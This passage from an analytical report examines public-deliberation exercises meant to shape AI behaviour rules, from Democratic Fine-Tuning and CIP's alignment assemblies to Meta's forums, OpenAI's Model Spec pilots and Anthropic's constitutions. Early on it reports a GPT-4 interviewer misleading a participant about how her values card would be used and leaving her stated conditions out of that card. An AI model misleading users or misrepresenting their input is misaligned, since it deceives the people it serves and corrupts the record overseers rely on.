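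A private interview still has advantages. Nobody can dominate it, and there is no majority to please. Democratic Fine-Tuning gave each person about 15 minutes on one question, whereas an equal share of the speaking time at Meta's 2023 forum would have been about 12 minutes for all the proposals together. People may also tell a chatbot things that they would not tell strangers on a video call. In an interview the team published, one woman began by calling abortion murder, then said that she had once thought she was pregnant at college and would have had an abortion.

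The same interview shows how much the interviewer can shape the result. GPT-4 summed up her view in a card, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. That was misleading, since the study was collecting values for a shared model. She objected again, and the chatbot asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. Her last answer was "Yes but only with fellow Christians", but the card in the published transcript includes neither that condition nor her opposition to abortion.

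The chatbot avoided the disagreement. A human opponent, such as a Muslim participant, might have asked her why a chatbot should support her faith and not his. She might then have changed her mind or defended her condition, and either way the organisers would have learned where she stood.

The Meaning Alignment Institute claims that Republicans and Democrats agree on values once they get past slogans. The design of its interview weakens that claim, because it replaces political positions with something more personal and so removes much of what the parties disagree about before anyone votes. People may well share more values than their slogans suggest, but a company would still have to decide whether its chatbot may advise against an abortion, and a values card about respecting a user's beliefs does not settle that.

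A chatbot that follows the same instructions in every interview can push all 500 participants in the same direction, and a larger sample would not correct this. In a forum with many small groups, a persuasive speaker affects only one group, and different speakers push in different directions. Organisers could randomly assign participants to interviewers with different instructions or underlying models and compare the resulting cards.

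### First answers and reflective answers

None of these four projects is known to have asked participants the same question about AI behaviour before and after they reflected. Democratic Fine-Tuning came closest, because its transcripts contain each person's first reply. The team used a language model to score how ideological these replies were, and found no relationship between the score and how well people later felt their values expressed what they cared about. The analysis did not compare first replies with later opinions.

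The Meaning Alignment Institute writes that people endorsed their cards as representing what they care about "even more than their prior responses", but the survey it describes asked only about the values people had submitted and voted for. To support the claim, the team would have had to show participants their first reply next to the card and ask which they preferred.

Sharma and colleagues report that similar values came up in the private chats and in the group discussions. Everyone chatted with the AI system first, so the study cannot show what the groups would have said without that preparation, or what people would have concluded with more time alone.

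An experiment could separate the effects of private interviews from those of group discussion. Organisers would ask everyone to rate a few concrete rules, such as whether a chatbot may advise against an abortion. They would then randomly assign people to a private interview, a group discussion, both, or neither (the control group), and ask for the same ratings again. The first three groups would receive the same briefing, so that differences in information aren't mistaken for an effect of discussion.

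## The Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies

OpenAI's grant teams each built and tested one method, whereas the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) started from a decision it wanted the public to influence, found a partner and then picked a method. CIP's term "alignment assembly" therefore covers anything from a two-week online vote to an afternoon of moderated discussion.

### What an alignment assembly involves

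In CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the "alignment" in the name means bringing technology into line with collective values, and the "assemblies" bring ordinary people together for a "participant-guided conversation" about what they need, hope for and fear from AI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, CIP's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, think an organiser has to settle which decision to affect, whom to ask, how to phrase the question, and which tools will reach those people.

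CIP also looks for a "committed audience", meaning a company or public body that agrees in advance to take the results into account. OpenAI agreed to meet some of the participants and respond to the final report, but did not promise to adopt anything in it. CIP took no money from the AI developers and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*.

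An organiser could complete all these steps with a questionnaire, although CIP refers to a conversation in its definition. The table shows what the main exercises included.

| Exercise | Subject | Did participants discuss it? | Same people asked before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking with OpenAI, June 2023 | Mostly AI policy | Only six of about 1,000 | No |
| Taiwan, online vote, 2023 | AI policy | No | No |
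| Taiwan, workshops, August and September 2023 | AI policy | Yes | None mentioned |
| Polis exercise with Anthropic, 2023 | Chatbot behaviour | No | No |
| Taiwan, deliberative poll, March 2024 | Mostly duties of platforms and government | Yes | Yes |
| Global Dialogues, 2024–2025 | Use of AI, trust in it and some AI behaviour | Probably not | None mentioned |

CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* lists two more assemblies from 2023, both on policy. One asked delegates to the Summit for Democracy how generative AI would affect democracy. The other asked how Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, should respond when developers train AI on works under those licences.

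### Ranking AI risks with OpenAI

CIP wanted this exercise to guide evaluations, the tests developers run to measure a particular risk in a model. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that evaluations suit public input because one test doesn't rule out another. If people worry about both manipulation and bias, a developer can build a test for each.

Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans used the wiki-survey platform All Our Ideas to say what mattered most to them in "making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants chose between two statements at a time and could add their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants.

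Each statement's score depends on how often it won. A score of 67 presumably means that it won about two thirds of its contests.

| Statement (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI; over-reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| People don't get overly attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends | 37 |
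| AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote the five highest-scoring statements, although they had contributed only a third of the pool. This is a good argument for letting the public add statements. Several of these statements also combined multiple demands in one sentence, which helps in a paired vote because a voter who cares about any one demand has a reason to choose the statement.

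CIP concluded that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a Wild West. The highest- and lowest-ranked statements support this, but the statement comparing AI to nuclear weapons came third from last, so participants did not simply prefer more regulation to less. They also could not vote for stopping AI, because CIP had removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL" on the grounds that nobody could act on it.

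The finding on over-reliance is weaker. The winning statement combines a call for public understanding with a warning about reliance, and the votes can't show which part people supported. When CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories, those on understanding came second on average, while those on AI's effect on thinking skills came twelfth. The fear that AI will erode critical thinking, which features prominently in CIP's report, came largely from a later meeting.

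Six participants talked with OpenAI at that meeting. CIP had asked who was interested, contacted the first few volunteers and interviewed them briefly before inviting them. One woman said she saw herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT, just as people had come to rely on GPS and stopped memorising routes. One man had thought he could teach his chatbot new traits, but found out that chatbots generally don't learn from individual conversations. Anthropic's Polis participants had no chance to find this out before asking for a chatbot that learns from its mistakes.

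Six volunteers cannot show how the other 994 would have voted after a similar conversation, and CIP does not describe a second vote. OpenAI says it also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. CIP does not mention them in its description of the sample, so it is unclear whether their votes affected the ranking.

A ranking also measures priority rather than support. The low score for preventing attachment to chatbots means that participants usually put other concerns ahead of it, not that they were happy about attachment. At Meta's forum four months later, two thirds of American participants wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship even before they deliberated. Organisers deciding whether to adopt a rule would learn more by asking about it directly.

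### Taiwan's online vote and workshops in 2023

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined CIP's project in May 2023. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* describes the two stages of its first assembly in detail. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on Polis, about 21 each. Ninety-five per cent of those who voted on whether AI-generated content should label its sources said it should.

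The ministry used the more contested statements to choose topics for discussion. One was that people can trust the government to use AI in its work. Of the 48 voters, 36 per cent agreed and 5 per cent disagreed, so most must have passed. They were more unsure than divided, which is also a good reason to hold a discussion.

The workshops took place in Taipei and Tainan, separately from the in-person meeting that Recursive Public held in Taiwan. They began with a short play in which an office worker enters a photo competition with an image partly made by AI, and a judge objects. Participants then discussed the benefits and risks of AI at tables led by facilitators, and proposed policies in a second round. The six topics included copyright, education and the government's use of AI, but not how a chatbot should treat its users.

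The workshops involved real discussion, but the 95 participants were mostly volunteers from a related ideas competition, along with some invited experts. More than 60 per cent worked in digital technology or design. The ministry mentions no survey before or after the workshops. Comparing the participants' proposals with the Polis votes would not isolate the effect of discussion, because the two groups differed.

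The ministry also found that participants did not always know enough about the topic of their table. It recommended choosing a single topic in future, or inviting people from a particular occupation.

### Taiwan's deliberative poll in 2024

The next assembly, on 23 March 2024, focused more narrowly on how large online platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people read and see online. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the assembly with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using the same platform as Meta's forums.

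Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. They chose a sample from these by gender, age and region. In one afternoon, participants received a briefing, met in 44 small groups and put questions to eight experts. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 447 people attended and 436 completed both surveys.

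Recruiting by random text message is closer to a textbook deliberative poll than using YouGov's panels, but the sample was still unrepresentative. About 88 per cent of participants had a college degree or higher, and about 93 per cent used a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for about 54 per cent. The organisers weighted the answers by gender, age and region, which would not correct either imbalance.

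The table gives the percentage in favour of some of the proposals. The first figure in each pair is calculated from the second figure and the change, both of which the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Before → after |
|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1 → 55.6 |
| Platforms should teach users to recognise sources and AI-generated content | 92.0 → 82.7 |
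| Government should suspend AI systems that break integrity standards until someone reviews and corrects them | 90.4 → 83.5 |
| Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 92.8 → 90.1 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5 → 85.3 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2 → 86.2 |

Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points, far more than any shift in a country's full sample at Meta's 2023 forum. The ministry mentions no control group, but people rarely change their answers this much just because they are asked twice, so deliberation is by far the most likely cause. The ministry doesn't explain the fall, but one guess is that participants heard that publishing an algorithm helps people manipulate it.

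The other changes are harder to attribute to deliberation. Support fell on 14 of the 15 proposals for which the ministry reports changes in percentage support, mostly by less than 7 points. Support had started at around 90 per cent, which left more room to fall than to rise, and extreme ratings tend to soften in a second survey even without deliberation. The ministry says it ran significance tests on the average ratings but does not publish the results.

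The ministry's and Liu's summaries of the results both mention a 2.6-point rise in support for technology that detects AI-generated content, but neither mentions the 27.5-point fall. That fall was on the one proposal where deliberation clearly changed opinion.

The two proposals on responsibility have a problem also seen in Meta's forum. The organisers had presented self-regulation and government supervision as alternatives, but after the discussion at least 71 per cent of participants must have given "primary" responsibility to both. The ministry would have learned more if participants had had to choose one.

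Participants' general views of AI also became both more positive and more negative. On separate questions, the share who saw a positive impact on their daily lives rose from 67.2 to 76.5 per cent, while the share who saw a negative impact more than doubled, from 16.1 to 34.9 per cent.

Few of the proposals concerned chatbot behaviour. The closest were the one on diverse sources and a proposal that generative AI rely mainly on internationally accredited information. After deliberating, 83.7 per cent supported the second.

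On 17 April, Audrey Tang, who headed Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and was also on CIP's alignment assembly team, presented the conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The ministry's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records Tang describing "overwhelming support after deliberation" for citing sources, labelling AI-generated media and suspending users who persistently deceive others. That is accurate, but the proposals closest to these measures had all been slightly more popular before deliberation, so the companies could have learned from the first survey that the public wanted them.

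### Global Dialogues

CIP's next project was a regular series instead of a single event. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds, held every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, the company Prolific recruits the participants, who spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, the platform the Collective Dialogues team used. Some questions recur in every round so that CIP can track the answers over time. Others come from companies, governments or researchers, who can add a question to a round or commission a round on their own topic.

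CIP uses the term "deliberative discussion" for Global Dialogues but does not describe how participants would discuss anything with each other. If Global Dialogues works like the Collective Dialogues project, participants see other people's opinions but cannot reply to them. CIP's post on human–AI relationships says it "surveyed" about 1,058 people, which is probably a more accurate description than "deliberative discussion".

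Repeating a question every two months shows how public opinion changes over time, but not how taking part affects people's views. With about 1,000 people in each round, a difference of 4 percentage points or less between two rounds could be due to chance. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that "slightly more people" agreed in each of three rounds that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives, but such a small rise could easily be noise. Each round also averages only about 14 people per country, too few for national results.

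Published figures on this question vary. CIP's post on human–AI relationships reports that 38 per cent of respondents trust AI to make better decisions than "government representatives". CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 per cent agree that AI could make better decisions than "local elected representatives". The index reports that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, which is a broader claim, since somebody can think an AI system would make better decisions about road repairs without trusting it more in general. CIP publishes the question wording and data for each round, so readers can check them before using any of these figures.

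Many of the published findings concern how people use AI. For example, 42.8 per cent of respondents turned to it for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. Others concern how AI should behave. Only 28 per cent agreed that a system should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

### Why CIP chose speed and breadth

CIP wanted to work in months rather than years, arguing that companies are already making the decisions. It points out that societies are still arguing over the basics of social media. Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that the team could have spent ten years designing a perfect process but instead ran a series of pilots to show what was possible.

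CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) argues for consulting the public repeatedly and more widely. Many harms become visible only after a company releases a model, so a single consultation beforehand will miss them. CIP also wanted more overlap between the people who make decisions about AI and the people those decisions affect, which meant working in more countries and languages.

These are good reasons to ask often and widely, but the need for speed is a weaker reason to leave out discussion. Taiwan's expert committee met on 6 February 2024 to review the briefing material, and the ministry presented the results to the companies ten weeks later. The organisers had help from a university that had already run deliberative polls with Stanford, so a newcomer would need longer, but probably months rather than years.

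Breadth is much harder to achieve when participants also discuss the issues. Taiwan's organisers needed a platform, briefing materials, experts and an afternoon from each of 436 participants, who spoke a common language. Doing the same in 70 countries every two months would be a far larger undertaking. The ministry warned after its 2023 workshops that few people have time to attend a whole event and that a single event works best with 20 to 50 participants, though Stanford's software later allowed it to bring together many more.

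How much discussion changes the results depends on the question. On most of Taiwan's proposals, a quick survey would have given the ministry much the same results as the deliberative poll. On algorithms, a survey would have shown 83 per cent support for a legal duty, but by the end of the afternoon support had fallen to barely more than half of participants.

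## Tracing public input into company rules and models

A change of opinion, such as the one on algorithms in Taiwan, affects users only if it leads someone to write a different rule that a product then follows. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that public input has influenced their work. Checking this requires tracing a recommendation from the survey to the product, but most of the published records end before the product.

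### What a complete trail contains

A proposal from Meta's 2023 forum would let chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete them. The proposal did not say how users should find out, so if a company adopts it, whoever writes the rule has to decide that without guidance from the participants. One product team might only add a line to the terms of service, while another might put a notice beside every reply. The table follows the recommendation through an invented company.

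| Step | Example | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Survey result | Participants favour memory that users know about and can delete | Exact wording, with both surveys' figures for participants and the control group |
| Decision | The company accepts this for adults but postpones it for teenagers | Who decided, when and why |
| Written rule | "Tell the user when a reply draws on an earlier conversation" | Old and new text side by side |
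| Product | Engineers add a notice and a delete button | The first version that includes them |
| Behaviour | The chatbot uses deleted information in 3 of 500 test conversations | The test, and the old version's score on it |

The company should also write down what it plans to do before it sees any results from the forum. If it had already decided to add a delete button, for example, the forum confirmed that decision but did not cause it. Without this record, outsiders can't tell whether the forum led to the decision, and after a year or two the staff may not remember either.

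### Meta's claimed uses of the 2023 forum

Meta says it used the 2023 results in four ways. The results guided features that tell users what the AI is doing, such as notifications, and informed the company's approach to chatbot memory. They also helped a team of design and product experts decide that AI agents should have "a more neutral user experience" by default. Participants' concern for vulnerable users informed product strategy.

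| Claimed use | Closest result from the forum | Did deliberation change that opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications and user controls | Less support for secret use of past conversations, more for use that people know about and can delete | Yes, in Brazil, Spain and the United States |
| Memory, as long as users know | 67 to 78 per cent in favour before, 74 to 84 per cent after | Clearly only in Spain |
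| More neutral default | No clear match | Unknown |
| Vulnerable users | Meta cites no survey result | Unknown |

Only the first use is based on an opinion that measurably changed through deliberation in several countries. Even in that case, Meta could have justified notifications without a forum, because the first survey had already shown that people disliked secrecy. The forum gave Meta a stronger reason to add the delete button.

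Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users are aware of it. At least two thirds of participants in each country already held this view before deliberating. Meta may well have used this finding, but an ordinary survey would have produced the same result.

The neutral default is harder to check because Meta doesn't define "neutral", which could mean a plain tone, no personality or no political opinions. If it means predictable answers, 63 per cent of Germans already preferred those to edgy ones for information chatbots before the forum. If it means a less humanlike design, the forum hardly supports it, since support for humanlike chatbots did not clearly fall in any country. In addition, the forum was about chatbots, and Meta did not ask the public about agents until 2024.

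The concern for vulnerable users may come from the discussions, since Meta receives the main themes along with the survey results. A concern raised there can be useful to a product team even if no survey question covers it. But for outsiders to trace its influence, Meta would need to publish the theme, roughly how many groups raised it and what the team did about it.

Meta has been more specific about an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. It says that forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform. This is easier to check than any of the four uses of the 2023 forum, because a reader can find out when the named tool appeared and test it.

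This is partly because Meta picks topics broad enough to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". It says the 2023 forum was meant to give lasting direction for many product decisions. Broad topics make good use of an expensive event, but a general preference for transparency is compatible with almost any design that includes a notice.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists no detailed specification of intended behaviour for Meta's Llama models. Without one, outsiders cannot compare the wording of Meta's rules before and after a public forum.

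Meta's *Human rights report* states that findings from the 2024 forum informed the company's approach to user controls and personalised agents. It repeats the findings but does not name a control that Meta added or changed. The report also describes a separate pilot in which members of the public say what makes a model culturally relevant. Meta planned to turn their answers into open datasets that could make Llama more useful in different cultures. The effect of this input may be easier to trace, because anybody could use such a dataset to train one model with the public's preferences and one without, and compare them.

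### OpenAI's Collective Alignment team

When its grant programme ended in January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team was to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's models, and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes.

The first Model Spec followed later that year. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presents it as a continuation of the company's collective alignment work and says that the people who train models would use it as a guideline. OpenAI therefore had a public text that it could change in response to a recommendation, which Meta lacks. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed both the models' behaviour and proposed rules.

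OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the fullest attempt so far to connect public opinion with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible responses to each. Participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked the responses and gave their reasons. They also scored ready-made criteria for a good response and wrote their own.

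To compare people's rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A random ranking of four responses would, on average, put three of the six pairs in the same order as the participant. If OpenAI's figure is a share of pairs, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, 80 per cent is about three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Some of that agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Spec. Having the model rank the responses again without the Spec would show how much.

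OpenAI then used two methods to look for edits to the Spec that would narrow the largest gaps. In the first, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with participants. In the second, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed a preference that the automated method missed, which was that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

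The proposals went to internal review. OpenAI accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, gives three of the outcomes:

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Allowing it | Clarified that the Spec allows it, whatever the topic |
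| Political content tailored to particular people | Allowing more of it | Kept the restriction, citing the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Postponed a change until it had done more research and product work |

The only adopted edit in this table is what OpenAI calls a clarification, meaning that the Spec's principles already matched the participants' views and only the wording was unclear. In the other two cases, the public wanted a substantive change and did not get it at the time.

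### Who deliberated in 2025

The exercise had no deliberative phase. Participants had to explain their rankings, but they received no briefing and did not share their reasons with one another, so the rankings are raw input. When OpenAI writes of "deliberation" over the proposals, it means deliberation by its own staff.

This made it easier for OpenAI to set the results aside. The company explains that participants judged each response by itself, so they might have approved of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence. It adds that the study was not designed to make people consider wider effects such as targeted political persuasion. These are fair reasons not to act on the rankings alone. But OpenAI designed the study and could have told participants about these risks, then asked them again. If participants had still supported tailored political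 content after a briefing on mass manipulation, the company would have needed a better reason to refuse it.

OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals either, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It could easily have checked by sending the three outcomes above back to the same 1,000 people. OpenAI concludes that it needs methods that give people more context and time to deliberate, and that more consequential changes require more deliberation and expert input.

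Public records also don't fully show whether edits to the Spec changed the models. OpenAI keeps dated versions of the text and a public changelog, so readers can check whether an edit appeared. However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) states that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it, so an edit doesn't prove that ChatGPT behaves differently. OpenAI's account of the 2025 exercise reports no comparison between models with and without the adopted edits.

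### The public's role in the 2026 Model Spec

One of the firmest commitments in the October 2025 Model Spec is that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* named collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company was funding for this purpose.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. The public appears only as a source of feedback, alongside research and real-world use. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asks people where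 they disagree with the new balance. Neither article mentions a new public survey behind the changes or a commitment to adopt what the public recommends.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the commitment to human control unchanged. The Spec remains the only source of "root" instructions, the rules that neither developers nor users can override. Humanity has no procedure for changing those rules, so the commitment depends on OpenAI's willingness to listen.

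The new Spec contains a sensible rule about reflection, though it applies to individual users. GPT may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. A company could apply the same rule to the public by telling people about the risk it has in mind and then asking them again.

### Anthropic's later constitutions

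At least one principle from Anthropic's Polis exercise reached a commercial model. In the Claude 3 model card, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, and said the principle came from its research on Collective Constitutional AI. Disability bias had fallen especially sharply in the research model trained on the public's principles, which may be why Anthropic chose this principle.

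This is the clearest trail any of the three companies has left from a public statement to a model that people use, and it began with raw input. But it covers very little of the public constitution, which had 75 principles. Other principles may have influenced Claude, but a similar idea in a later constitution would not prove it, because Anthropic's own version already contained about half the concepts in the public one.

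In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the character and values it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on the new constitution. A single public principle is much harder to trace in a document like this than in a numbered list. Anthropic could publish a table showing whether the current constitution includes, conflicts with or omits each of the 75 principles.

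### Who chooses the questions and who decides

Critics argue that exercises like these give the public little power, since the company chooses the questions beforehand and decides afterwards what to do with the answers. In *Going Public*, published in 2023, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. They found piecemeal projects that gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the labs. Interviewees mentioned the cost, fears of exploiting participants and the lack of incentive to be open about such work. Aviv Ovadya, who also worked on the Chain of Alignment method, has since proposed "Democracy Levels" with colleagues. These grade organisations by how far democratic processes make their decisions. An organisation that asks the public for advice but keeps the decision for itself would rank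 low on such a scale.

The interviews took place before most of the exercises described here, but the criticism largely applies to them. Meta sets the criteria for its topics, and OpenAI selected the prompts in 2025 and acknowledges that its selection shaped the feedback. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Public input therefore has the most influence on defaults, which users can often change themselves, and the least on fixed rules, where users have no other way to object.

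The companies have reasons for treating the input as advice. OpenAI's reviewers also considered safety policy, changes already under way, whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and dangers that individual rankings would not reveal. OpenAI calls its sample of 1,000 people small relative to the world's population. Those people were not elected and would not be accountable if a rule caused harm. Meta says its forums often address long-term questions, so the results may influence several decisions over time.

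These reasons justify a company's right to refuse a recommendation, but it can still promise to answer each one by a fixed date and explain its decision. OpenAI came close to this in 2025 by explaining some of its refusals. Meta's list of uses doesn't mention any recommendations the company turned down, so readers can't tell how often Meta disagreed with participants.

A company can also make public input binding on part of a decision and keep control of the rest. For example, if its lawyers rule out "never" as an answer to how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot, the company could remove that option in advance and promise to adopt whichever other option wins after deliberation.

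## From changed opinions to better rules: testing the inference

A company that has to write one rule on chatbot memory may have each participant's answers from before and after a weekend of deliberation. One reason to follow the later answers is that people had by then learned more and heard objections. *Change for the Better*, a paper on how deliberation changes opinions, identifies a "buried premise" in this reasoning. Even if deliberation is good in theory and changes opinions in practice, the changes are improvements only if they come from what the theory values, such as reasons and evidence. If they come from social power or conformity, deliberation could make existing inequalities worse.

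For rules on AI behaviour, the full argument has four premises:

1. Reasons and information changed people's opinions, rather than social pressure, a slanted briefing or trying out a chatbot.
2. The changed opinion has a better claim to guide the rule than the original one.
3. The changed opinion stands for people who did not deliberate.
4. The gain survives when a company turns opinions into general principles and trains a model on them.

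Researchers have studied the causes of opinion change in deliberative polls for years. Hardly anyone has checked what happens to deliberated input in training.

### Did reasons and information cause the change?

A control group can show that a forum changed opinions, but not which part of the forum did it. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment that partly separated the components of a deliberative poll. In March 2002, 133 people from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend discussing whether to expand passenger flights at the local airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received briefing materials on both questions.

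The researchers randomly chose half of the 16 small groups to discuss the airport first, while the other half started with revenue-sharing. Everyone answered the questionnaire again after this first session, so people who had not yet discussed an issue could serve as a comparison for those who had. By the end of the event, everyone had discussed both issues. The table shows how far average opinion had moved after the first session, on scales from −1 to 1.

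| Issue | People who had discussed it | People who had not yet discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Towards sharing revenue without compulsion, away from local control | 0.313 | −0.012 |
| Towards ending airport passenger service, away from expanding it | 0.168 | 0.085 |

One sentence in the draft swaps the two groups on revenue-sharing, but the rest of the text supports the order shown here, as does J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. The session at the event clearly caused the change on revenue-sharing, and the other half of the groups moved by a similar amount when they took their turn. On the airport, the two columns did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and much of the movement seems to have happened before the weekend, as people read the briefing or talked to friends and family.

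The briefing alone had almost no effect on opinions about revenue-sharing, possibly because many people had not read it closely. People who had not yet discussed the issue improved by only 6.3 percentage points on factual questions about it, compared with 40.4 points among those who had. Sending out an information pack may therefore not inform the people who receive it. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the small groups from that of the experts, because each session included both.

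Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has less effect on prominent issues, where people have already heard the arguments. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue-sharing seven times. If they are right, deliberation should change more opinions on how a chatbot stores its history than on whether AI will take people's jobs. The effects of deliberation may also shrink as chatbots become familiar. The steep fall in Taiwanese support for disclosing algorithms fits this explanation.

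Opinions can shift during deliberation even on prominent issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 523 registered voters in September 2019. Few issues in American politics were more prominent than immigration, yet Republicans' opinions on the most hardline immigration proposals shifted by 40 percentage points. Organisers therefore can't use prominence alone to decide which questions need deliberation.

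Social pressure could also change opinions in the small groups. Members might converge just to avoid disagreement, or defer to men, the better educated or the better off. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* describes a third possibility, group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way talk each other into a more extreme position.

Researchers who run deliberative polls looked for all three patterns in 21 of these events, five of them online. They examined 2,601 cases, each covering one small group's opinions on one issue. If social pressure were the main cause of change, each pattern should appear in far more than half of the cases.

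| Pattern | Share of cases | Average size on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions drew closer together | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| The group moved further in the direction it already leaned | 45.4% | Moved 0.022 the other way |
| The group moved towards the starting view of its more advantaged members | 44.7–48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | Between 0.015 away and 0.008 towards |

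These effects are tiny, even though people changed their first answers. Average opinion across a whole event moved by 0.092, about a tenth of the scale.

The result is good evidence against strong conformity. However, the study compares participants only with themselves, so answering twice could account for the slight convergence and hide some polarisation. The method also can't detect a slanted briefing. If every group reads the same one-sided briefing, they may all move in the direction it favours without any group becoming more uniform or deferring to its richer members.

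Some participants in Meta's 2023 forum also tried out a chatbot between the two surveys. If this changed their opinions, the forum caused the change through the chatbot trial rather than through the arguments.

Deliberative polls also protect participants from pressure to conform in ways that other methods don't, by asking for no joint verdict and discouraging shows of hands. In the Collective Dialogues project, by contrast, participants saw after each round what share of the group agreed with them. This is useful feedback, but it also tells people what the majority thinks. Evidence that deliberative polls produce little conformity therefore doesn't apply to every platform that organisers call deliberative.

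### Does the changed opinion have a better claim?

Fishkin asks readers to imagine a jury that votes once before the trial and once after. Nobody would convict a defendant on the basis of the first vote. Fishkin also cites a Japanese deliberative poll from 2011 on whether to move the state pension to individual investment funds. Support for the move fell from 69 per cent to 29 per cent once people considered that they would carry the investment risk themselves. A government that followed the earlier majority would have given people a pension that most of them rejected once they understood it.

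In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders draws the opposite lesson from juries. She concedes that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", since deliberation promises to settle disagreements by giving reasons. But she argues that race, gender and class affect who speaks and whom others believe, so a discussion reproduces the inequalities of the surrounding society. Further argument doesn't necessarily help, because prejudice rarely takes the form of a bad reason that somebody could refute. For example, a juror may take a woman's evidence less seriously without noticing.

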